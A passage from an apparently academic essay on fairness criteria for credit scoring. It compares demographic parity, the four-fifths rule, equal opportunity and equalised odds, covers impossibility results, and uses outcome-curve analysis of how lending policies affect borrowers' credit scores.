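The penalty works like a subsidy of λ/g(A) for each loan to group A and a tax of λ/g(B) on each loan to group B. In the example, if group A is 18% of applicants and λ is 0.09, the subsidy is 0.5, which equals the expected loss on an applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying. With a slightly larger λ, the bank accepts everyone in group A with that score, and the gap closes. Raising λ further changes nothing. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the gap, the gap shrinks as λ rises but never closes, because the penalty on a very small gap is close to zero.

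The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, uses a ratio:

SR(A) / SR(B) ≥ 0.8.

The four-fifths rule comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines use it as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring practices that disproportionately affect one group. Hertweck and her co-authors report that companies selling hiring algorithms nonetheless treat it as a strict requirement. They also report that the web demonstration of AIF360, a tool for detecting bias, counts a model that passes the rule as satisfying parity.

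In the example, the single-threshold ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, which fails. If group A is small, the cheapest way to pass is to keep accepting 50% of group B and raise group A's rate to 40%. More generally, when the rule forces the bank to change its policy, SR(A) is 0.8 times SR(B), and the bank stops where

0.8 g(A) u(QA) + g(B) u(QB) = 0.

Comparing selection rates by their ratio can give a different impression from comparing them by their difference. Selection rates of 1% and 2% fail the rule, though they are one percentage point apart. Rates of 72% for group A and 90% for group B pass, even though the gap is 18 points and group A's refusal rate is nearly three times group B's.

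Another way to soften parity is to apply it only among people who are alike in some respect, such as salary. Wachter and her co-authors favour this version, conditional demographic parity, when an institution can justify taking that characteristic into account. The rule's effect depends heavily on the characteristic. If the bank conditions on whether people repay, the rule becomes equalised odds. If it conditions on the score itself, a single threshold satisfies the rule, and the gap in overall selection rates can remain as large as before.

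### Careless selection

Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors criticised demographic parity in 2012, and Hardt and colleagues took up two of their objections. One is that an institution can satisfy the rule by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, perhaps on purpose. In an example from Dwork and her co-authors, an employer interviews underqualified minority candidates so that the interview rates look equal, then hires only white applicants. Friedler and her co-authors reply that the rule should apply to the final hiring decisions, which would reveal the discrimination.

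That reply doesn't help if the institution chooses carelessly at the final stage. A bank trying to maximise its return has no reason to do this deliberately, since it gains by taking the best applicants in each group, but it may not know who they are. Hardt and his co-authors note that the problem can arise naturally when there is little data on one group. Suppose the bank has no useful scores for group A and chooses 20 of the group's 100 members at random. On average, about 12 repay and 8 default, compared with 18 and 2 when the scores work. A regulator who checks only the selection rate won't notice the difference, because the rate is 20% in both cases.

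Without parity, though, the bank refuses everyone in group A if all it knows about an applicant is the group's base rate of 59%, which is well below the bank's break-even point of 80%. Under parity it has to lend to some of them, so it has a financial reason to find out which ones will repay. Until it does, the additional defaults hurt group A. A regulator could limit this harm by also checking how often borrowers in each group repay, but it would then need some outcome data.

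### The perfect predictor

Hardt and his co-authors also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. If the bank knew exactly who would repay, it would lend to the 59% of group A and the 74% of group B who would do so. To satisfy parity, it would have to refuse some of the good borrowers in group B or lend to people in group A who would default.

The bank's choice of common rate depends on group A's share of applicants. Between 59% and 74%, the marginal applicant in group A costs the bank 4 and the one in group B earns it 1. If group A makes up at least a fifth of applicants, the bank cuts group B's rate to 59%. It then refuses 15 more of every 100 people in group B, all of whom would have repaid, and nobody in group A gains. If group A makes up less than a fifth, the bank raises group A's rate to 74%. It then lends to 15 more of every 100 people in group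 A, and all of them default.

Wachter and her co-authors' argument suggests the reply that a perfect predictor only reproduces the records perfectly, so if the records are biased, its predictions are too. This is a good answer when a model predicts arrests and a court wants to know about crimes. It is less convincing for loans, because a default costs the bank money whatever caused it. A defender of parity can still say that the difference in base rates is unjust, but lending to people who are certain to default is a poor remedy.

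A better reply is that real scores are far from perfect. In the example, raising group A's selection rate from 20% to 50% adds 30 loans for every 100 people in the group, and 21 of those loans are repaid. The single threshold excludes those 21 good borrowers along with the 9 who default. This reply gets weaker as scores improve, because the bank refuses fewer good borrowers in group A by mistake and more of the additional loans go to people who will default.

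## The case for equal true positive rates, and for equalised odds

A bank that knew exactly who would repay could satisfy equal opportunity without changing any of its decisions, because its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues designed the rule to allow this. They hold that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and that a lender who makes no errors can hardly be discriminating.

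With a real score, the bank can't be sure who will repay, and somebody has to bear the burden of that uncertainty. In the made-up example, the bank uses a single threshold and refuses 41 of the 59 good borrowers in group A and 29 of the 74 in group B. Hardt and colleagues want to move this burden from the applicants to the institution, because the institution can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data and the applicants can't.

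Suppose the bank learns to divide the 30 people in each group with a 0.7 chance into 20 with a 0.9 chance and 10 with a 0.3 chance. Under a single threshold, the true positive rates rise from 31% and 61% to 61% and 85%. The gap narrows from 30 points to 24, so the bank has less to correct to satisfy equal opportunity. The selection rates rise to 40% and 70%, which are still 30 points apart, so the bank is no closer to demographic parity. But if the bank improves its predictions only for group B, the gap in true positive rates grows to about 55 points.

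This gives the bank a reason to study group A in particular. An unconstrained bank may decide that a small group isn't worth studying and refuse most of the group's good borrowers. Equal opportunity requires it to accept as large a share of good borrowers from that group as from other groups. Until it can identify them more accurately, it has to lower the group's cut-off and bear the losses from extra defaults.

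### From a score to a policy

Hardt and colleagues propose keeping the score and changing only the cut-offs. The bank needs to know how many people in each group have each score, and what share of them repay, in order to choose the cut-offs. It then needs only an applicant's score and group to apply them. If the score is already the best estimate possible from the bank's data, no policy built directly from those data can do better under the constraint, and if the score is nearly optimal, the resulting policy is too.

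The method uses an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. When the cut-off is above every score, the bank accepts nobody, so the curve starts at the bottom left. If the score is useful, the bank accepts good borrowers faster than bad ones as the cut-off falls, so the curve climbs steeply at first. It then flattens and ends at the top right, where the bank accepts everyone. If the score is useless, the curve is a straight diagonal line.

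In the made-up example, each group's curve has these points, joined by straight lines because the bank can accept any share of the people at a given score:

| The bank accepts | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| p = 0.9 only | 5%, 31% | 19%, 61% |
| p = 0.7 and above | 27%, 66% | 54%, 89% |
| Everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The same cut-off falls at a different place on each curve. To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank picks a point at the same height on each curve, but equalised odds requires a single point that the bank can reach in both groups.

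A higher ROC curve for a group means that the score separates good borrowers from bad ones more accurately in that group. It doesn't mean that more people in the group repay. In the 2003 credit data, Hardt and colleagues found that the scores were most accurate for white people.

### The cut-offs under equal opportunity

Let t be the true positive rate that both groups share. Suppose the bank raises t slightly. Group A's would-be successes make up g(A) × BR(A) of all applicants, where BR is the base rate, so the bank has to accept more good borrowers in proportion to that number. It can't pick them out individually. If the marginal applicant has a success probability of p(QA), the bank has to accept 1/p(QA) such applicants to get one good borrower, and it expects to earn u(QA) on each. The same reasoning applies to group B, so the bank should stop raising t when

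g(A) BR(A) u(QA)/p(QA) + g(B) BR(B) u(QB)/p(QB) = 0.

Liu and colleagues prove this result, including the case where the sum jumps past zero because scores come in steps. QA and QB are the lowest scores the bank accepts in each group, as in the condition for demographic parity. That condition had only g and u because every accepted applicant counted towards the constraint, whereas here only those who succeed count.

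The ratio u/p is the bank's expected return for each additional good borrower. If the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, the ratio equals 1 − 4(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.9, this is about 0.56. At p = 0.7, the bank takes on an average of 0.43 defaults for each good borrower, and the return is −0.71. At p = 0.4, it takes on an average of 1.5 defaults for each good borrower, and the return is −5.

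| Common true positive rate | Return per good borrower in A | Return per good borrower in B | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 31% | +0.56 | +0.56 | positive |
| 31% to 61% | −0.71 | +0.56 | 0.41 g(B) − 0.42 g(A) |
| 61% to 66% | −0.71 | −0.71 | negative |
| Above 66% | −5 | −0.71, then −5 | negative |

If group A makes up less than about 49% of applicants, the bank raises A's true positive rate to 61% and leaves group B's unchanged. It accepts everyone in group A with the top score and about 26 of the 30 people with the middle score, so A's selection rate rises from 20% to about 46%. If group A is any larger, the bank cuts group B's true positive rate to 31% by refusing half of B's top scorers, and nobody in group A gets an additional loan. The claim that the rule moves the burden to the institution is then only partly right, because good borrowers in group B bear some of it.

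### Why equal opportunity is usually more cautious than parity

When group A is small, demographic parity raises its selection rate to 50%, compared with 46% under equal opportunity. The top half of group A contains 66% of its good borrowers, while the top half of group B contains 61% of B's. Equal selection rates therefore give good borrowers in group A a better chance of being selected than those in group B. Hardt and colleagues found the same reversal in the credit data, where demographic parity made it easier for good Black borrowers to qualify than for good white ones. The cut-offs and the bank's profit under equal opportunity both lay between those under a single threshold and those under demographic parity.

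Dividing by p also discourages the bank from accepting very low scorers, because finding good borrowers among them is expensive. Moving from the middle score to the lowest one in group A multiplies the loss per applicant by four, from 0.5 to 2, but the loss per good borrower by seven. The factor BR(A) has the opposite effect, since it reduces the weight of a group with few good borrowers. In the example, the two effects nearly cancel when the bank decides which group to adjust, so the switch comes at 49% rather than 50%.

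Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the difference is certain. They assume that the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with A's shifted downwards, and that the chance of success rises linearly with the score. Then, for any selection rate higher than the share of group A that scores above A's average, there is a range of group sizes where parity selects A at a higher rate than this and equal opportunity selects A at a lower one. If the distribution is symmetrical, this guarantee covers only selection rates above about half.

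Unlike parity, equal opportunity can reduce lending to group A. This happens when A has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate. In the first section's example of a sharply divided group, the bank accepted 49% of A's good borrowers and 46% of B's. Unless group A makes up about two-thirds of applicants, the cheapest way to close that gap is to refuse about 2 of the 30 people in A who would otherwise get loans. Yet A is disadvantaged by any ordinary standard in that example, because a smaller share of A than of B scores above each possible cut-off.

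### Equalised odds and random refusals

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so both groups must be at the same point on the graph. The bank can reach any point on a group's curve, and points below the curve by using a lottery. Suppose a cut-off of 650 gives a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60%, while a cut-off of 550 gives 40% and 90%. If the bank assigns half the group to each cut-off at random, the group's rates average 25% and 75%. Everyone above 650 gets a loan, nobody below 550 does, and those in between have an even chance.

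Equalised odds restricts the bank to points under both groups' ROC curves. The best of these lie on whichever curve is lower at each false positive rate, so the score can be no more useful for the well-predicted group than for the other. This gives the bank a stronger incentive than equal opportunity does to improve its predictions for the group with the lower curve, because until it does, its more accurate predictions for the other group earn it no extra profit.

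In the made-up example, the curves cross at a false positive rate of about 15% and a true positive rate of 46%. If group A makes up 30% of applicants, this crossing is the bank's best choice. The bank then accepts all 20 of A's top scorers and about 13 of the 30 people with the middle score. In group B it accepts about 38 of the 50 top scorers, chosen by lottery. It refuses the other 12, who each have a 0.9 chance of repaying, while lending to people in group A who have a 0.7 chance of repaying. Under equal opportunity, all 12 would get loans.

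Many people would object to being refused a loan at random, especially since the refusals don't help anyone in group A. Hardt and colleagues advise institutions to adjust cut-offs only when they can no longer improve their data. That is sensible for a bank, but it doesn't help the applicants refused in the meantime. The stronger reply is that, if scores vary continuously, an institution can avoid random refusals by choosing equal opportunity, which drops the requirement on false positives. In the credit data, equalised odds made it slightly harder for good borrowers in every group to get loans.

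### What the impossibility results rule out

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated for both groups. Both claims were true, and two mathematical results explain how they could be.

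*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for scores that are estimated probabilities. The scores must be calibrated within each group, people who would succeed must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who would fail. The paper proves that no score can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

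The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate b. Let s be the average score of those who would succeed and f the average of those who would fail. Then

b s + (1 − b) f = b, which gives f/(1 − s) = b/(1 − b).

If s and f are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so b must be too. The exception is perfect prediction, where s = 1 and f = 0 and the division is impossible. In the made-up example, good borrowers have an average score of 0.66 in group A and 0.79 in group B, and future defaulters average 0.49 and 0.60. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

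Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let V be the share of accepted people who succeed. Then in each group

FPR = BR/(1 − BR) × (1 − V)/V × TPR.

If two groups have the same V and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, a positive is a high-risk rating, and the outcome being predicted is reoffending rather than success. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk ratings had the same V for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

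Neither theorem rules out equal opportunity or equalised odds. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, the rules of Hardt and colleagues don't require the decisions to be calibrated. A bank can keep a calibrated score and apply different cut-offs to it, but it gives up equal repayment rates among the people it accepts from each group. Under equal opportunity in the made-up example, about 79% of accepted borrowers in group A repay, compared with 90% in group B. Another lender that knew only who had been approved would have reason to trust an approval less if it went to someone in group A.

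A calibrated score and a single cut-off can even be combined with equalised odds. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the resulting decisions. They show that this works if, in each group, the average success rate is at or above break-even among the people accepted and below it among the people refused. The equalised-odds policy above meets this condition. Someone could give the bank a coarser score that labels each person with the average success rate of the accepted or refused people in their group. The labels would be 0.82 and 0.47 in group A, and 0.90 and 0.64 in group B. This score is calibrated, and a bank with a single cut-off at 0.8 would make exactly the equalised-odds decisions without looking at anyone's group.

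But whoever produces the coarser score has to use group membership and hide information from the bank. The 12 top scorers in group B who lose the lottery get a label of 0.64, although their chance of repaying is 0.9. Reich and Vijaykumar also find that more informative data make the combination possible in more cases, which supports the argument for investing in data.

If the score itself must meet the conditions, there are fewer options. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error, or one weighted combination of the two, measured by average scores. The best way to do this is to take the group with the more accurate scores and replace the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. They find this unsatisfactory, especially in health care and criminal justice, because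 chance would decide whose information is used.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes varying how much information the institution collects about people in each group instead. In its comparison, both groups had substantially fewer false positives and false negatives than under random withholding, for the same total amount of information. The method works only where there is more to find out, but a lender can often ask for another document before refusing someone.

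### Objections to relying on outcomes

Equal opportunity depends on how many people in each group would repay, and the bank doesn't observe this for the people it refuses. This is less of a problem for an unconstrained bank, which needs accurate estimates only near its break-even point. Under equal opportunity, the bank must also estimate how many low scorers would repay, because they count towards the true positive rate. Suppose the 50 people in group A with the lowest score have a 0.6 chance of repaying, not 0.4. A bank using a single threshold would still refuse them, and by its own standard it would be right to. But group A now has 69 good borrowers, not 59, so a bank that believes it is accepting 61% of them is accepting only 52%.

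Credit-bureau records help in estimating whether people refused by one lender would have repaid, since they show how those people handled their other debts. The records are less informative about people with few accounts, and someone who keeps up with a phone bill might still default on a mortgage.

Recorded outcomes can also be biased, and Wachter and her co-authors argue that equal opportunity then carries the bias into the decisions. Hardt and colleagues agree that the outcome may be unreliable or biased, and say that each application needs its own scrutiny. They also identify a limit that remains even when the records are perfect. For example, one lender's score might combine an applicant's financial history with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. Another lender's score might measure only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to be lower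 in group A. Most people would call the first score profiling and the second one reasonable.

Hardt and colleagues construct a pair of cases like these with the same joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes, so any test that uses only those three variables gives the same result for both. Both scores violate equalised odds, and the rule requires the same correction, which removes the profiling in one case and amounts to affirmative action in the other. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, and that satisfying the rule doesn't prove fairness. This is a good defence of equal opportunity as a diagnostic test, but a weaker defence of a law requiring every lender to satisfy it.

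Equal opportunity also places no limit on how many people who would fail are accepted. In the made-up example, it raises the false positive rate in group A from 5% to 24%, above group B's 19%. Hardt and colleagues accept that future defaulters in minority groups will find it easier to get loans, but reply that the company bears the cost and can reduce it by predicting better. But a default also harms the borrower. Equalised odds would remove the difference in false positive rates, but would require the random refusals described above.

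The line between people who would succeed and people who would fail is less clear than the formulas imply. Ramnarayan (2018) points out in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* that the outcome may not be settled when the institution decides. Two applicants might be alike in every way until one of them loses a job a year later and defaults. It is hard to see why only the luckier one had a claim to an equal chance. If such luck explains most defaults, the people with a claim to equal treatment are those with similar prospects, which is the argument for a single threshold. Equal opportunity is more persuasive where success depends on something already true of the applicant that the score does not reflect, such as a skill or a careful attitude to debt.

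Ramnarayan also objects that equal error rates count every wrongful refusal equally. A refusal usually hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, because an extra dollar matters more to someone with little money. He proposes weighting each wrongful refusal by its estimated harm, based on the applicant's income, and equalising the average harm across groups. A poorer group would then need a higher true positive rate than a richer one. His proposal for loans leaves out defaults, which are also likely to hurt poor borrowers more for the same reason.

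## The case for judging a policy by what happens to people

None of the three constraints depends on how a loan affects the person who gets it, so a bank can satisfy any of them and still leave group A worse off. Liu and colleagues argue that people who defend a constraint as protection for a disadvantaged group usually rely on intuition, and they propose modelling the effects of the decisions instead.

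Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues more broadly that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from profit maximisation. This is true of Becker's test, which a lender passes by choosing its most profitable cut-off, whatever happens to its borrowers. The criticism applies less to demographic parity, which usually requires a different cut-off, though parity doesn't measure what happens to borrowers either.

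### The outcome curve

An accepted applicant's score changes by c₊ after repayment and c₋ after default, so the expected change is Δ(x) = c₊ p(x) + c₋ (1 − p(x)). This is zero when the repayment probability p(x) equals the applicant's break-even point, q* = −c₋ / (c₊ − c₋). If a default lowers the score by twice as many points as repayment raises it, q* is 2/3.

Since people the bank refuses keep their scores, the change in a group's mean score is the sum, over all scores, of the expected changes for the people accepted:

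Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x).

If the bank accepts group A's applicants from the highest score down, each selection rate β gives one value of Δμ. The outcome curve plots Δμ against β.

The curve starts at zero, since a bank that accepts nobody changes no scores. Its slope at β is Δ(QA(β)), the expected score change for the next person the bank would accept. That person's score is never higher than the previous person's, and Δ rises with the score, so the slope never rises as β increases and the curve is concave. Typically it climbs, flattens and then turns down.

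Four selection rates divide up group A's curve:

- βS is the rate under the single-threshold policy.
- β* is the best rate for the group. The next applicant's expected change has fallen to zero, and Δμ is at its highest.
- β′ is the rate beyond β* at which the group does exactly as well as under the single threshold.
- β₀ is the rate at which the group's mean score is back where it started. Beyond it, the policy does active harm.

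If the bank's break-even point is stricter than the applicant's, the rates come in that order, and the curve has these regions:

| Group A's selection rate | Outcome compared with the single threshold | Mean score compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Below βS | Worse (relative harm) | Higher |
| Between βS and β′ | Better (relative improvement) | Higher |
| Between β′ and β₀ | Worse (relative harm) | Higher |
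| Above β₀ | Worse (relative harm) | Lower (active harm) |

A group can suffer relative harm in two ways. Below βS, the bank refuses people who would, on average, gain from a loan. Above β′, it accepts so many people who, on average, lose from a loan that their losses cancel out the gains from the other extra loans.

Some groups have simpler curves. If even a group's lowest scorers gain on average, its curve rises all the way and the best acceptance rate is 100%. If even its highest scorers lose on average, the curve falls from the start and the best rate is zero.

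### Why a single threshold usually does no active harm

Liu and colleagues prove that the single-threshold policy never lowers a group's mean score if applicants gain on average whenever the bank does. In the lending model, this means p* is at least as high as q*. They think this is realistic because a bank can lose the whole sum it lends but earns only interest if the borrower repays. In the running example, the bank breaks even at 0.8, above the q* of 2/3.

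The proof is that everyone the bank accepts is above the bank's break-even point, and therefore above their own break-even point, so every term in the sum for Δμ is positive.

The same condition means that βS is no higher than β*. The bank stops lending while the next applicants would still gain on average, so the single threshold is safe for group A but generally too cautious, and a constraint could help.

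The condition can fail if the lender has some protection against default. A lender that holds valuable collateral or sells its loans to investors may profit from borrowers who end up worse off on average, in which case a single threshold can also do active harm.

### When the constraints help and when they harm

Demographic parity raises group A's selection rate from βS towards group B's single-threshold rate, and the increase is larger when group A makes up a smaller share of applicants. On group A's outcome curve, the rate first enters the region of relative improvement. If group B's single-threshold rate is high enough, group A's rate may then pass β′ and even β₀.

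This explains why parity can help or harm. Liu and colleagues prove that if group B has the higher single-threshold rate and group A has room to improve, parity helps A over some range of group sizes, and that if B's rate is above β₀, parity does active harm whenever A is small enough. When A is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to A than by giving up good ones to B. The section on parity gives the group size below which the bank exceeds a given rate. Setting that rate to β₀ gives the limit for active harm, and setting it to β′ gives the limit for relative harm, which covers a wider range of group sizes. Small minorities, whom such rules often aim to protect, are therefore the most exposed to this harm.

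Equal opportunity, which requires the bank to match true positive rates instead, can help or harm for the same reason. It can do active harm only if group B's true positive rate under the single threshold is higher than the one group A would have at β₀. At β₀ the bank has usually accepted most of group A's good borrowers, so this condition is harder to meet.

Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity is safer in the case described earlier, where the groups' score distributions differ only by a shift and the chance of success rises linearly with the score. If β₀ is also higher than the share of group A that scores above A's mean, then for some range of group sizes parity does active harm while equal opportunity raises A's mean score. In this setting, whenever parity raises the mean, equal opportunity does too.

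The condition on β₀ is that lending to everyone in group A who scores above the group's mean would raise that mean. Liu and colleagues call this reasonable, but it is hard to meet for a group with a low base rate. Suppose half of group A scores above its mean and a third of the group would repay. Even if every good borrower were in the top half, only two-thirds of that half would repay. If a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as much as repaying raises it, lending to that half would leave the group's mean unchanged. By the broad measure of default in the 2003 credit data, the base rate for Black people was about a third.

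Equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, can also harm group A by selecting too few of its members. This can happen when A has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate, as in the earlier example of a sharply divided group. Under the condition on break-even points, a selection rate below βS always means relative harm, because the people refused would have gained on average.

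### Why no ranking holds in general

Liu and colleagues found that parity can harm group A where equal opportunity helps it, and vice versa. The bank's gains and losses, the score distributions and the group sizes determine the selection rates, but whether those rates are good for group A also depends on c₊ and c₋, which the bank has no reason to consider.

In the running example, when group A is small, the single threshold accepts 20% of the group, equal opportunity 46% and parity 50%. The additional borrowers accepted under equal opportunity and parity all have a 0.7 chance of repaying. If a default harms a borrower twice as much as repayment helps, these borrowers benefit on average, so parity is the best of the three policies for group A and the single threshold is the worst. If a default harms a borrower three times as much, they lose on average and the order is reversed, even though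 the bank makes the same decisions.

### Choosing the policy from the outcomes

Someone who can estimate the outcome curve well enough to judge a constraint could use it to choose the policy directly. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the benefit to group A while limiting how much profit the bank gives up:

maximise Δμ for group A, subject to U(single threshold) − U ≤ δ.

Changing group B's cut-off would use up some of the allowance δ without helping group A, so the bank leaves it unchanged. It lowers group A's cut-off until it reaches β* or uses up the allowance, whichever comes first. Each additional loan up to that point benefits its recipient on average, so this policy can't do relative harm, and nobody in group B loses a loan. Under parity, how far the bank lowers group A's cut-off depends partly on how creditworthy group B is, which has no bearing on whether the next person in group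 A would benefit.

The policy may still leave a gap between the groups' selection rates. If group A does best when the bank accepts 50% of its members, and the bank accepts 70% of group B, the rates stay 20 points apart no matter how much profit the bank is willing to give up. People who value equal access for its own sake will find this unsatisfactory.

A planner could also balance the two aims without a fixed allowance, by adding the applicants' score changes to the bank's profit with a weight w. The planner accepts anyone for whom u(x) + wΔ(x) is positive. Solving for p(x) gives a cut-off of

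[(u₊ − u₋) p* + w(c₊ − c₋) q*] / [(u₊ − u₋) + w(c₊ − c₋)],

which is a weighted average of the bank's break-even point and the applicant's. With w at zero, this is the single threshold. As w increases, the cut-off approaches q*.

If the planner uses the same w for both groups, the formula gives everyone the same cut-off, which is lower than the bank's. An applicant in group B just below the bank's cut-off would gain as much from a loan as an applicant in group A with the same score, and the loan would cost the bank the same. Justifying different cut-offs therefore requires an argument that gains in group A matter more. One could argue that people in group A are poorer, so a given benefit means more to them, or that the planner owes the group something for past injustice.

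Changing w does not change p(x). Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use this point to argue against the common practice of hiding race from a predictive model. They argue that a preference for equity may change the thresholds but should not change the predictions. Their college admissions example shows that including race as a predictor can increase both equity and efficiency. A college that wants to admit more students from a group can use the better predictions to find those most likely to succeed.

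### How both groups can lose

We can also work backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it. Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that, for any set of yes-or-no decisions, some set of weights on individuals would lead a planner with a fixed number of places to make the same decisions. We can then ask whether those weights are defensible.

In the lending model, the number of loans is not fixed, and the constraints can be hard to justify in this way. If a constraint pushes lending to group A beyond β*, the bank loses money on the marginal loan and the borrower is worse off on average, so no positive weight on group A's outcomes could justify the loan. If the constraint makes the bank refuse people in group B who are above its break-even point, both the bank and those applicants lose, and only a negative weight on group B's outcomes could justify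 the refusal.

Parity can leave both groups and the bank worse off than a single threshold would. When group A is small, the bank may raise A's rate beyond β′ and cut B's slightly below its single-threshold rate. A defender of parity would then have to say that narrowing the gap is worth something even when nobody gains from it.

Hu and Chen show that both groups can lose even if every acceptance counts as a benefit. They measure a group's welfare by its selection rate. Their institution trains its own model rather than starting with a fixed score. The model, a support vector machine, draws a boundary through the data to separate likely successes from likely failures. The fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership is related to a person's position relative to that boundary. The institution redraws the boundary each time the limit, ε, gets stricter.

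As ε falls and the constraint tightens, most small changes move nobody across the boundary. They make the model fit the data less well without benefiting any applicant. At certain values of ε someone does cross, but it may be an accepted applicant who is now refused, with nobody accepted in return. Hu and Chen tested this on Adult, a widely used set of US census records, comparing women and men. As the constraint tightened, the two groups' selection rates rose and fell irregularly. Some stricter settings left both women and men with lower selection rates than looser settings did.

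An institution that always prefers the stricter setting therefore violates the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, a planner should too. Hu and Chen accept that a sum of welfare may leave out some reasons to limit inequality. They want designers to state those reasons, because otherwise a system may harm disadvantaged people only to improve its result on a fairness measure.

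This problem can't arise if a bank keeps a fixed score and only moves its cut-offs. Liu and colleagues prove that as the penalty on a gap in selection rates increases, group A's rate moves in one direction, from its single-threshold level to its level under parity. In Hu and Chen's model, a stricter limit can also change how applicants rank against one another, so their result is a stronger objection to building a fairness constraint into the model's training than to applying one through thresholds. It also supports Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to leave the predictions unchanged.

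### Seeing the options before choosing

Regulators usually choose a constraint before they know its effects. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining the effects first. The method estimates separately how each combination of decision and outcome affects the institution and the applicants. A social planner then judges how the applicants' benefits are spread across groups. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest possible gap between the groups' average benefits, while a Rawlsian planner wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible.

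For each kind of planner, the method finds the Pareto frontier, which is the set of policies where improving either the institution's utility or the planner's measure of fairness would make the other worse. The people involved look at the frontier and choose a policy from it.

One standard can reduce the bank's utility far more than the other. In a test on German Credit, a set of loan records, the bank could satisfy the Rawlsian planner by using separate rules for each group and still keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Closing the gap completely, as the egalitarian planner wanted, left the bank with less than 75%. A regulator who had required equality in advance would not have known how much more utility the bank could have kept under the other standard. Gupta and colleagues also found that the policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity often gave poor trade-offs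 between the bank's utility and the applicants' welfare.

They also consider policies under which the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score, so that people near the cut-off face a lottery. These policies often improved the egalitarian frontier but made little difference to the Rawlsian one. This may be because, as Liu and colleagues found, a threshold policy is best for both the bank and the group at any given selection rate, so a lottery at the same rate leaves the group worse off. A lottery can still narrow the gap between groups if it holds back the one that is doing better. In tests on synthetic credit data, lotteries improved the egalitarian frontier only when the bank earned more from a good loan than it lost on a bad one, the reverse of the usual assumption about lending.

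Someone still has to decide who gets to choose a policy from the frontier. A bank that supplies the estimates has an interest in overstating how much money fairness would cost it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities may be disputed or badly estimated. They recommend involving the people affected and checking how much the results change under different assumptions.

### Who supplies the outcome model?

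All of these methods require someone to estimate how a loan affects the borrower. A lender that exaggerates the harm of default can make β* look lower than it is and justify refusing more applicants from group A. Liu and colleagues agree that their alternative could be a basis for regulation only if the outcome model is accurate. Demographic parity is harder to manipulate this way because a regulator can check it from the lender's decisions alone.

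But using these constraints to improve welfare still requires assumptions about outcomes. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both leave out the harm that a default does to the borrower. A regulator who adopts either rule to help group A is relying on a rough model of outcomes without testing it.

To decide whether the bank should lend a little more, a regulator also needs only the slope of the curve at the current selection rate, which is the expected score change for the next applicants in line. The bank could lend to a random half of the people just below its cut-off and compare their later scores with those of the other half. This would also capture any harm from refusal. If these applicants lose 10 points on average when refused and 5 when accepted, accepting them is still better for them. Liu and colleagues allow for this by replacing Δ(x) with the difference between the two effects.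 Their theorems still hold as long as the group's mean score doesn't fall when the bank uses the single threshold.

Applicants may also care about things the model leaves out. Someone who needs money for medical treatment could reasonably accept an expected drop in credit score. A broader measure of well-being would account for this, but it would be harder to estimate. A bank that refused the loan for the applicant's own good would also be overruling that person's judgement.

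### What the average hides

Between β* and β₀, each additional borrower loses points on average, but group A's mean score still rises because the highest scorers' gains outweigh those losses. A policy can therefore avoid active harm to the group while harming most of the people it was meant to help. A stricter test would require the marginal borrower to gain on average, which means stopping at β*.

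A loan can lower a borrower's credit score even when the expected change is positive. In their simulation, Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points to a score and default removes 150. A borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying then gains 7.5 points on average, but three in ten such borrowers default and lose 150. They leave the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals to future research.

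One way to take these losses more seriously is to give lost points extra weight. Δ(x) still rises with the score, so the outcome curve keeps its general shape, but the weight can determine whether a constraint helps at all. If each lost point counts double, the applicant's break-even point rises from 0.67 to 0.8. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan also breaks even at 0.8, so the single threshold is then the best policy for group A as well, and no constraint can improve on it.

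## A worked example: four policies applied to the same two groups

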